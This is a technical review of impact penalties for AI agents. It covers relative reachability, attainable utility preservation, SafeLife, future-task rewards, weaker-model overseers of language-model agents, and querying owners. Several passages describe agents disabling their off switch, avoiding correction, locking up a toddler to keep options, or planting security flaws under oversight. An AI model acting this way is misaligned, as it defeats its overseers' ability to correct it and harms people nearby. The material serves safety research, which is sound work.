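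A robot may not know in advance what it can undo, but it can learn this from the order in which it observes things, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). If it has often seen vases become shards, and never the reverse, it can infer that the change goes only one way. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a learned estimate of reversibility with a command that returns the agent to an earlier state. In two test environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99%. The estimate did harm when used without the command, and most of the improvement came from the command, which has no equivalent for a broken vase.

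### Counting the states that remain

*Relative reachability*, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, measures how many options the robot has removed. For every possible state *s*, it compares how easily the robot can reach *s* from the baseline and from the actual state, and then averages the losses:

impact = (1 / number of states) × sum over all *s* of max(0, reachability of *s* from the baseline − reachability of *s* from the actual state)

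Suppose the robot's model of the kitchen has three features. The vase is whole or broken, the fridge door is open or shut, and the milk is in the fridge or on the table, which makes 8 states. If γ is 1, each reachability is 1 or 0, and the formula gives the fraction of states that the robot has put out of reach. After moving the milk, the robot can still reach all 8 states, because it can put the milk back. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the 4 states with a broken vase, so the impact is 4/8, or 0.5.

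With γ below 1, a reversible change also has some impact, because undoing it takes time. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose that moving the milk takes 7 steps and an open door, while working the door or breaking the vase takes 1 step. The door is shut before and after each change:

| Change from the baseline | States still reachable | Impact with γ = 1 | Impact with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk on the table | 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
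| Vase broken | 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Both | 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With γ at 1, any λ above 0.8, however large, makes the robot take the careful route. With γ at 0.99, the usable range is 0.88 to about 225. The discount also reintroduces a small incentive to offset, but the robot has a reason to return the milk only when λ exceeds about 18, because the trip takes 7 steps.

Discounting matters for damage that somebody could repair. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Krakovna explained that breaking a vase the robot can mend still counts as a loss under the discounted measure, because an intact vase now takes more steps to reach. If mending takes 200 steps, breaking the vase has an impact of about 0.41 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the impact is 0, even if the robot never mends the vase.

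Relative reachability also works with the sealed carton. The seal doubles the number of states to 16. Breaking the seal alone leaves 8 of them reachable, for an impact of 0.5, and breaking the vase too leaves 4, for an impact of 0.75. The robot saves the vase and brings the open carton when λ is between 1.6 and 17.2.

But the penalty for further damage shrinks quickly. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a room with two vases has four states, and breaking one vase has an impact of 0.5. Breaking the other as well would leave only one of the four states reachable, for an impact of 0.75. With more vases, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the tenth adds only 0.001. A robot that has already broken nine vases would take four extra steps to spare the tenth only if λ were above 400. Relative reachability therefore gives ten broken vases almost the same impact as a hundred,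 though it gives one broken vase only about half as much.

The choice of features still matters. If the model also includes a chipped vase, there are 12 states, and breaking the vase leaves 4 of them reachable. The measured impact of breaking it rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small grids, each designed to expose one fault. *Sushi* tests for interference with the customer's sushi on the conveyor belt, and *Vase* tests for offsetting after the vase is rescued from the belt. *Box* reuses the grid from Leike and colleagues in which the shortest path traps a box in a corner.

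The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility (which is based on goals instead of states). They also compared penalties on losses alone with penalties on changes in either direction. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour, and 0 meant the fault the grid was designed to expose.

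| Penalty | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back | Traps the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | no | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, starting state | yes | no | no |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction | no | yes | no |
| Undiscounted relative reachability of losses, inaction | no | no | no |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | no | no | no |

Unreachability scored 0 in *Box* with every baseline. If the agent pushes the box the safe way, it can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. Both paths therefore incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability scored close to 1, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable. Attainable utility did about as well.

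An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in *Sushi* and 0.98 in *Vase*, so those two grids mainly test for faults that a penalty introduces. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0 in *Sushi*, because the agent took the dish. Unreachability avoided this fault, but "arguably, for the wrong reason", according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*. The agent could never get back to the starting state in that grid, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

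The *Vase* result depends partly on a poorly designed reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward. A change to the grid prevented this.

A fourth grid gave the agent a way to disable its off switch. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered changes in either direction. In the baseline the switch ends the run, so an agent that stays on only gains options. But a penalty on gains also discourages the robot from making improvements that people want.

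These experiments are stronger evidence that a suitable λ exists than that an engineer could find it. For each penalty and grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average on the hidden score, which includes the side effects. An engineer who had such a score for a real kitchen could put it straight into the reward instead of tuning a penalty. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

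### Too many states to count

The exact method calculates reachability between every pair of states. A kitchen with 30 objects, each in one of two conditions, has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs, without counting the objects' locations. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead, or giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to the intended one.

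Their follow-up paper of 2020 shows that such shortcuts can lead to more side effects. Its method rewards the agent for being able to reach randomly chosen goal states later, which in a world without chance creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect coins with boxes in the way. The coins vanished when collected, so the task always required irreversible steps. With two coins and two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility caused 2 side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no such reward, while the exact version of the new method caused none. With three of each, the exact version ran out of memory. A version that used a neural network to estimate reachability still ran, but caused 1.04 side effects per episode, which is fewer than the 3 caused by an agent without the extra reward but still more than most owners would accept from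 a household robot.

More memory wouldn't solve the problem of how to represent the state. Filan pointed out on AXRP that no robot could return every air molecule to its earlier position. Krakovna replied that the description of the state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about, such as the colour of a vase. She hoped that a household robot would learn such features while doing its ordinary work, but she hadn't tried to build this. Relative reachability therefore depends on first finding the right features. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, asks researchers to state such dependencies openly instead of assuming that the difficult part is solved.

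### Limiting the robot's control

Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that a robot should avoid even being in a position to do damage. They would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Their candidate measure was *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that the robot's possible actions could carry about the state that follows. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the robot could bring about within a given time. Researchers usually reward empowerment, which leads agents to pick up keys and avoid walls, but Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it.

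They also explained why the plain version fails. A robot that can press a button to cut off the electricity to a million homes gets only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone. But a person who writes down everything the robot does gives it a great deal of empowerment. If the robot has four possible actions at each of ten steps, the notes could turn out 4^10 different ways, which is 20 bits of empowerment, although the notes may affect nothing else.

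The penalty can also encourage breakage. A robot that can reach all 8 states of the kitchen has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that has broken the vase has 2. Breaking the vase reduces the penalty by one bit because the robot can no longer choose to break it later. Amodei and colleagues still found the example encouraging, since it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general kind of influence.

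Penalising a loss of empowerment relative to the baseline would remove the reward for breaking the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues found a gap in this version too. Empowerment depends on how many states the robot can reach, not which ones. If the robot destroys one set of options and creates an equally large set, its empowerment stays the same and it gets no penalty. Relative reachability penalises the loss because it counts each lost state separately.

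## Measuring change by which goals can still be achieved

Relative reachability requires the robot to work out how to get to every possible state. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which replaces the states with a short list of auxiliary goals. The robot isn't asked to pursue these goals, but it loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue them.

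### Three goals in the kitchen

Suppose the engineer chooses three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, wiping the table and closing the blinds. Each has its own reward function. As the robot moves about the kitchen, it learns a set of *Q-values* for each goal. The Q-value Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the robot could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best for that goal. The penalty compares each Q-value with the one for pausing:

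penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over all goals *i* of |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, null action)|

Say the three goals are worth 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 if the robot pauses. Breaking the vase takes the first to 0 and leaves the others alone, so the penalty is 0.8. That number would double if the engineer doubled the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale, the sum of the Q-values for pausing. Here the scale is 2.4 and the scaled penalty is 0.8/2.4, or about 0.33. The robot then maximises

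AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

If the careful route left all three values unchanged, any λ above 1.2 would save the vase.

The robot can learn the Q-values for its auxiliary goals and the AUP reward by ordinary Q-learning. After each action, for each auxiliary goal *i*, it adds the reward it has just received for that goal to γ times the goal's best Q-value in the new state, and moves its old estimate towards the result. It updates its estimates for the AUP reward in the same way. Turner and colleagues proved that the estimates converge in a finite world, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The amount to learn grows with the number of goals, whereas exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

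Walking also incurs a small penalty, because each step takes the robot nearer to some goals and farther from others. A step changes each Q-value by a fraction of about 1 − γ, which is 0.4% when γ is 0.996. The 14 steps of the careful route then add about 0.056 to the scaled penalty and the 10 steps of the short route add 0.04, so the workable range of λ runs from about 1.3 to about 150. When γ is 0.9, the four extra steps of the careful route add at least 0.4, more than the 0.33 for breaking the vase, so no λ makes the robot choose the careful route. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where the best γ in one grid was about 0.996. Values closer to 1 did worse because the Q-values took longer to learn.

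Dividing by the scale increases the penalty for later damage. Once the vase is broken, the scale falls to 1.6, so ruining the blinds has a scaled penalty of 0.7/1.6, or 0.44, compared with 0.29 if the robot had ruined them first. Under relative reachability, by contrast, the tenth broken vase added almost nothing to the penalty.

In this example the engineer protected the vase by choosing a goal that needs it, which is hardly better than listing the vase as something to protect. Turner and colleagues propose, more surprisingly, choosing the goals at random. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the goal the designers intended may well be one of them. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a series of rounds in which the robot optimises a reward and the designers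 then notice a mistake and correct it. A robot that has kept other goals achievable can still do well after the correction.

### Why gains in ability cost points too

Because the formula takes the absolute value of each change, the robot also loses points for becoming better able to achieve its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included gains because of the off switch, even though nobody minds a robot that could wipe the table faster. As in the experiments with relative reachability, a penalty on losses alone gives the robot no reason to leave the switch working. A switched-off robot can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch just before the owner uses it saves all 2.4 units of attainable utility, and AUP includes all of them in the penalty. It includes the same amount if the robot switches itself off when nobody intended to. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value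 on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* averages only the negative changes across its imagined goals, so it lacks this protection against disabling the switch.

A drawback of this protection is that AUP penalises a robot for fetching a stepladder, because the robot can then do many more things, even if it needs the stepladder to reach milk on a high shelf.

The one-step comparison can also miss most of the effect of disabling a switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every moment the robot stays on, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling it now has a Q-value of 250 points. Pausing has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values are calculated as if the robot will do its best for this goal from the next step, when it would disable the switch. The penalty is therefore 1 point when it should be about 250. The rollouts described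 earlier solve this by simulating several pauses, after which the robot is off and the comparison includes the full difference.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one fault to avoid. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the fault. The default settings were λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. One version of AUP had no model of the world and learned from 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. The other versions used the Q-values it learned but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

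| Grid | Fault | No penalty | AUP with a model | AUP without a model | AUP, losses only | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushes a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Damage | bumps into a pacing person | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Correction | disables its off switch | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Offset | saves a vase, then puts it back on the belt | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
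| Interference | stops a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

In *Correction*, the agent can't reach its goal unless it disables the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the task unfinished. The version without a model couldn't compute rollouts, and it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values, it no longer finished a task in any of the grids.

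When the researchers varied the number of auxiliary goals in *Options*, five random ones were enough. The eight-state kitchen suggests why so few might be enough. A patient robot with a random goal would go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. The vase is whole in half the states, so for each goal there is an even chance that the highest-reward state is one of these. With five goals, the chance that breaking the vase affects none of them is only one in 32.

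Relative reachability failed two tests in this comparison, but that doesn't show that goals are a better basis than states. Turner and colleagues gave it an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, as Krakovna's group had in one version. AUP also failed *Offset* when it used that baseline, and *Correction* when it used that penalty. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise inaction baseline and a penalty on both gains and losses. They also note that it is a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state. Beyond these design choices, the main advantage they claim for AUP is that it should need less computation in larger worlds.

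### SafeLife

Random rewards for individual states work less well as the number of states grows. The highest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so breaking the vase in the eight-state kitchen lowers the best available reward from 0.89 to 0.80. In a kitchen with a billion states, a patient robot that lost half of them could still reach a state almost as good, and its penalty would be about a billionth. Learning the Q-values would also take far too long.

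*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Simple patterns can grow, oscillate or collapse in ways that are hard to predict. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In some levels it earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a marked area, and in others it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It then leaves through an exit.

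Green patterns, which play the role of vases in this world, stand near the agent's work and don't affect its reward. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, run it for the same period as if the agent had never acted, and average the positions of the green cells in each run. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two averages, roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one into the other. They rule out training an agent on this score because they want to test whether it can avoid damage that nobody has described to it.

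They also tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat in a still world. On the creation task, a λ of 1 cut the normalised side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, though it also cut the share of the task completed from 0.48 to 0.42. In levels where *spawners* keep producing yellow cells at random, the starting-state baseline made the agent interfere, as it does in the kitchen. On the removal task, a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the original scene. When the only task was to reach the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green cells.

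Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid to one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward even though nobody had chosen what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this goal and 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty was the average change in the auxiliary Q-values, without the earlier scaling.

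The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easier still levels | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, levels with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Create patterns, still levels with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells, still levels | about 75% | about equal |

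The last two rows show weak results for AUP. On the creation task with more green cells, it also took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent. On the tasks in both rows, the agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. But in the levels with spawners, where AUP did well, the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

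AUP's advantage in reward probably comes from how it treats reversible changes. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can move from either of two states to the other within *k* steps, the attainable utility of any goal differs between them by at most 1 − γ^*k* of its maximum. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back in five steps changes any attainable utility by at most 14% of its maximum. The starting-state penalty doesn't take reversibility into account, so an agent that moves a crate for good reason loses as many points as one that wedges it in a corner.

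The higher reward in two of the tasks is odd, because a penalty can't help an agent that already follows the optimal policy. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones, and suggested that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, although more goals had helped in the small grids, and the researchers had no explanation. An auxiliary goal made by a random formula, without the autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% in the levels with spawners but did little elsewhere. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above that it stopped moving. The results also varied with the set of levels, and the main comparison scored agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate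 test with a new level in every episode, one setting still greatly reduced side effects without a loss of reward. The SafeLife results therefore support the claim that an arbitrary goal can protect things unrelated to it, but they are little help to an engineer in predicting when it will.

### Rewarding the robot for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues took a different view of side effects in their 2020 paper. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want the robot to do something with it, such as put flowers in it. They therefore pay the robot for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know:

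future-task reward = β × average over tasks *i* of γ^*N_i*

*N_i* is the number of steps the robot would need to complete task *i* from its current state, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Each possible state is the target of one task, and all tasks are equally likely. The robot receives the full amount when its current task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step, as if the task might end at any time.

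In the eight-state kitchen with γ close to 1, a robot that finishes by the careful route can still complete all eight future tasks and earns β, while one that breaks the vase can complete only four and earns 0.5β. The careful route scores higher when β is above 0.8.

Now suppose the toddler is about to break the vase. If the robot locks the child up first, it can still do four future tasks that the broken vase would rule out, which adds 0.5β to its reward. Locking the door takes 5 steps, which lowers its reward by 0.5, so the robot does it whenever β is above 1. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second robot that has followed a baseline policy, such as standing still, since the start. The real robot earns the reward for a future task only if the second robot could complete it too, and that reward depends on how many steps the slower robot needs. If the second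 robot has stood still, the vase in its kitchen is broken, so the real robot gets no reward for tasks that need an intact vase and gains nothing by locking up the toddler.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents with a sample of ten future tasks and counted faults per episode. *Sushi* and *Box* are the grids from the earlier experiments. This paper's *Vase* grid has a vase on the shortest path to the goal, as in the kitchen example.

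| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These results are more useful to an engineer than the earlier ones for relative reachability because the researchers chose β using only the visible reward. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural network. An engineer could do the same in a real kitchen without a hidden score for side effects, although the robot would break some vases in the early trials if they started from a low β.

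The reward with a baseline never penalises gains in ability. If the second robot would be switched off, it couldn't complete any task, so the real robot loses no reward by disabling its own off switch. AUP avoids this fault by counting changes in both directions.

AUP and the future-task reward both measure what the robot itself could do. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the values in the future-task reward depend on the actions available to the agent, and proposes counting what others could still achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that both methods protect the agent's own options. Suppose the robot leaves the milk on a shelf that it can reach but its owner can't. The owner goes without milk, but the robot can still do everything it could before, so neither method discourages this much.

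### A robot that learns its goal later

These experiments show that AUP avoids particular faults, but not what problem the penalty solves. Turner acknowledges in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that calling AUP conservative was an informal judgement. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli look for a problem that something like AUP would be the right way to solve.

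The starting point is an assistance game in which the robot can't ask about the reward or infer it from the person's behaviour. Instead, at each step there is a fixed probability *p* that the person reveals the full reward, and from then on the robot maximises it as well as it can. The problem is to decide how the robot should act until then.

They proved that it should maximise a mixture of two quantities, with future steps discounted by (1 − *p*)γ:

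(1 − *p*) × average reward in this state + *p* × average attainable utility from this state

The averages are over all the rewards the person might reveal. In the kitchen, breaking the vase gains the robot 0.4 points now. If there is one chance in ten that the owner's true goal needs the vase and is worth 10 points, breaking it loses 1.0 point on average, so the robot should go around it. If the chance is one in fifty, the average loss is 0.2 points, so the robot should break the vase.

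The same solution can be written as a task reward minus a penalty for lost attainable utility, relative to a baseline policy. The penalty weight λ is then *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the person reveals the goal at the next step. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, and it approaches 0 as *p* does. Turner and colleagues mistakenly wrote that λ grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, and concluded that AUP becomes more conservative when correction is a long way off.

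Even with a small λ, the robot is more careful than that value suggests, because the vase stays broken and the robot keeps losing points at every later step. The total penalty for each unit of attainable utility permanently lost is λ/(1 − (1 − *p*)γ). With γ at 0.996, reducing *p* from 0.1 to 0.01 divides λ by 11, but the total falls only from 1.07 to 0.72.

In the game, λ depends on when the correction will come. Turner had earlier loosely suggested that λ reflects the designer's doubt about the reward, but the game represents that doubt by the range of rewards that the robot averages over.

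The solution also differs from AUP in that it rewards the robot for increasing its attainable utility, whereas AUP penalises it. This is because the game assumes that the person's message always gets through, whatever the robot has done. Turner and colleagues warn that in a real house, a robot trying to keep its abilities may prevent its owner from correcting it. AUP penalises gains to stop the robot from avoiding correction, so the game can justify only the penalty on losses. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution, and that choosing a baseline and a way to count changes "remains more of an art than a science".

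The researchers tested the idea in two grids, *Options* and *Damage*. An AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals and an agent with no penalty each acted for ten steps. The researchers then revealed a true goal and calculated how much reward each agent could still earn. Over 1,000 random true goals in *Options*, the AUP agent did better on 780, by 15.6 points on average. In *Damage* it did better on only 493, with an average lead of 1.2, and the researchers didn't know why the results differed.

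AUP led by 472 points in *Options* and 495 in *Damage* when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and trailed by only 2 and 20 when the true goal was the exact opposite. The second comparison is more telling because the AUP agent gave up very little even for a person who wanted the crate in the corner. The success with random goals is less impressive, since the researchers drew the true goals from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, and real owners' wishes don't come from that distribution.

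### Language-model agents

These penalties have rarely been tested on larger agents, even in 2025 and 2026. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, research on language-model agents has mostly examined side effects when evaluating a finished agent. One method replaces the agent's real tools with a simulation, so that evaluators can see risky actions without the actions doing damage.

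The closest test comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. AUP needs a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to compute for a language model. They replace the Q-values with scores from weaker models acting as overseers. Each overseer rates every action that the main agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between these ratings and the ratings of a cautious baseline action. After each step, λ changes according to a simple rule:

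new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 0 if the action was acceptable and up to 1 if it wasn't, α is the rate of violations the engineer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss ends up no higher than α if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers can distinguish it from every other action.

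They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for deception, theft and other unethical acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
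|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied by about 7 to 13 points between runs, so the first two rows are effectively equal. The reward fell more in a second game, where a target of 10% cut violations from 30% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332. In a separate coding test, the overseers reviewed changes from an agent that sometimes had instructions to plant security flaws. The rate of accepted flaws again stayed close to the target, and stricter targets left more problems unsolved.

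Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a grid where an agent crosses a field without harming the animals in it. There are more animals in summer than in winter, so no fixed λ suits the whole year. In one winter trial, the AUP agent with λ = 0.2 waited up to 33 steps at a time and visited 19 cells. The agent with the adjustable λ visited 36 cells but did more harm. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the one with the adjustable λ earned a total reward of 70 and the one with the fixed λ earned 62.

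These results support AUP's formula more than its central claim, which was that arbitrary goals would protect things nobody had named. In both cases the researchers had told the system what to protect. The overseers in the games judged actions against five named values, and the auxiliary goals in the field covered each species separately. Someone or something also has to recognise a violation before λ can rise, and a target of 10% permits a broken vase on one errand in ten. Overman and Bayati accept that their method suits frequent, moderate violations better than rare catastrophes.

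*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more direct penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some of the favours could harm a team that wasn't present. The penalty applied to harmful favours, so here too the harm was specified in advance. It cut the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%.

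## How much the penalty must know about what people value

An impact penalty is attractive because it seems to need no theory of human values. Nobody has to decide what a vase is worth, because breaking it removes options, and a formula can count options. The main objection is that the formula counts options nobody cares about in the same way as options that matter.

### A bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagined a robot that has to cross a shallow pool that has a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest way is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

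Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people want from the water. If any bucketful will do, the robot can dip the bucket back in. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nothing will restore it. The bucket and the kick could be physically identical in all three cases, so a penalty based only on the physical change would be the same in each.

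Every action does huge and irreparable harm by the standards of some conceivable goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never move. Rather than always walking round the bucket, the robot should kick it when kicking is useful and nobody cares about the water. Armstrong argued that those occasions can be identified only from people's preferences.

Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. An AI system earns points for the plant's output and loses points for each kilogram of waste, compared with an idle plant. Suppose it can choose between two reactions, each with output worth 10 points. One releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other releases 20 kilograms of oxygen.

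| Choice | Every kilogram counts as 1 unit | Toxic waste counts as 100 units per kilogram, oxygen as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 10 − λ | 10 − 100λ |
| Oxygen reaction | 10 − 20λ | 10 |
| Idle plant | 0 | 0 |

If every kilogram counts equally, the system chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 10 and shuts the plant down above that, so no λ makes it choose the oxygen. With the second set of weights, which reflects two facts about what harms people, it chooses the oxygen for every λ above 0. But many of the possible reactions in the example are unknown, and an engineer can't assign a weight to a waste product that nobody has thought of.

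### Some values, but not all of them

In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, Alexander Turner thought the framing was wrong. He saw the purpose of his own penalty, AUP, as stopping an agent from taking power away from people, so that they could still get it to do what they want. AUP doesn't try to work out what would leave people least affected. A far-sighted AUP robot would walk round the bucket because kicking it changes how well the robot could pursue most goals. Turner's answer suits a very powerful system better than a milk robot, which could take little power from anyone and whose owner mainly wants the vase to survive.

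Michael Cohen argued that a value-neutral penalty might get many cases right anyway. For most goals, knocking over a bucket of water sets the robot back by about the effort of refilling it with equivalent water. Suppose a jug stands in the vase's place, and the penalty is 0.1 points for each step needed to restore its contents. If the jug holds tap water, refilling it takes 2 steps. The penalty of 0.2 points is less than the 0.4 the short route saves, so the robot knocks the jug over. If the jug holds a salt mixture that takes 200 steps to prepare, the penalty is 20 points and the robot goes round. Both choices are sensible, although nobody has told the robot anything about people. Cohen wasn't sure that AUP would work in this intuitive way. The argument also fails for the bath water, because tap water would replace it for almost every goal except the one that matters.

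Victoria Krakovna replied that an impact penalty doesn't have to be value-neutral, as long as it needs less information about people's preferences than learning their values in general. She pointed to two places where the information can go in. The first is λ, which a designer can lower if the robot has to cross the pool to put out a fire. The second is a set of weights on the states or goals that the penalty covers. Lindner and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP in one form that includes these weights:

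impact = sum over all goals *x* of *w_x* × *f*(attainable value of *x* in the actual state − attainable value of *x* in the baseline)

The function *f* determines whether gains count as well as losses. An engineer could triple the weight *w_x* for every goal that needs an intact vase and set it to 0 for goals about dust. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing such values well enough for every possible state an open problem, since an engineer can get them wrong as easily as any other reward.

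Armstrong accepted Krakovna's position. He thought low impact requires some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Two parents who disagree about playpens will probably agree that the robot should spare the vase and ignore the dust. This is a good reason to expect the partial problem to be easier, but such agreement doesn't help with the bath water, because a stranger would pour it away. Cohen suggested having the robot infer the high-level features that people seem to care about and penalising irreversible changes to those. Researchers have tried several ways of getting such information, and some of them reintroduce much of the all-values reward.

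### Asking the owner what may change

The simplest way for the robot to learn what its owner values is to ask. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone unless the owner says it may change them. To decide which of them to ask about, it considers the owner's possible answers and picks out the features that its best plan would change under some combination of them. It never asks about a box in a far corner, because none of those plans would move it.

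The robot may ask the owner one question, about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose the milk robot has a third route that takes 12 steps and muddies a rug, for a reward of 8.8, and can ask about only one feature. If it asks about the vase and the owner refuses, it takes the careful route for 8.6, when asking about the rug might have led to 8.8, so the maximum regret is 0.2. If it asks about the rug and the owner refuses, it also gets 8.6, when asking about the vase might have led to 9.0 on the short route, so the maximum regret is 0.4. It therefore asks whether it may break the vase.

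Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets that the robot might dirty. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time. It did better than a faster, greedy method, especially when it could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. This version assumes that the robot already knows one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers cases where it doesn't. The method there aims to use as few questions as possible, on average, to find a safe route or prove that none exists.

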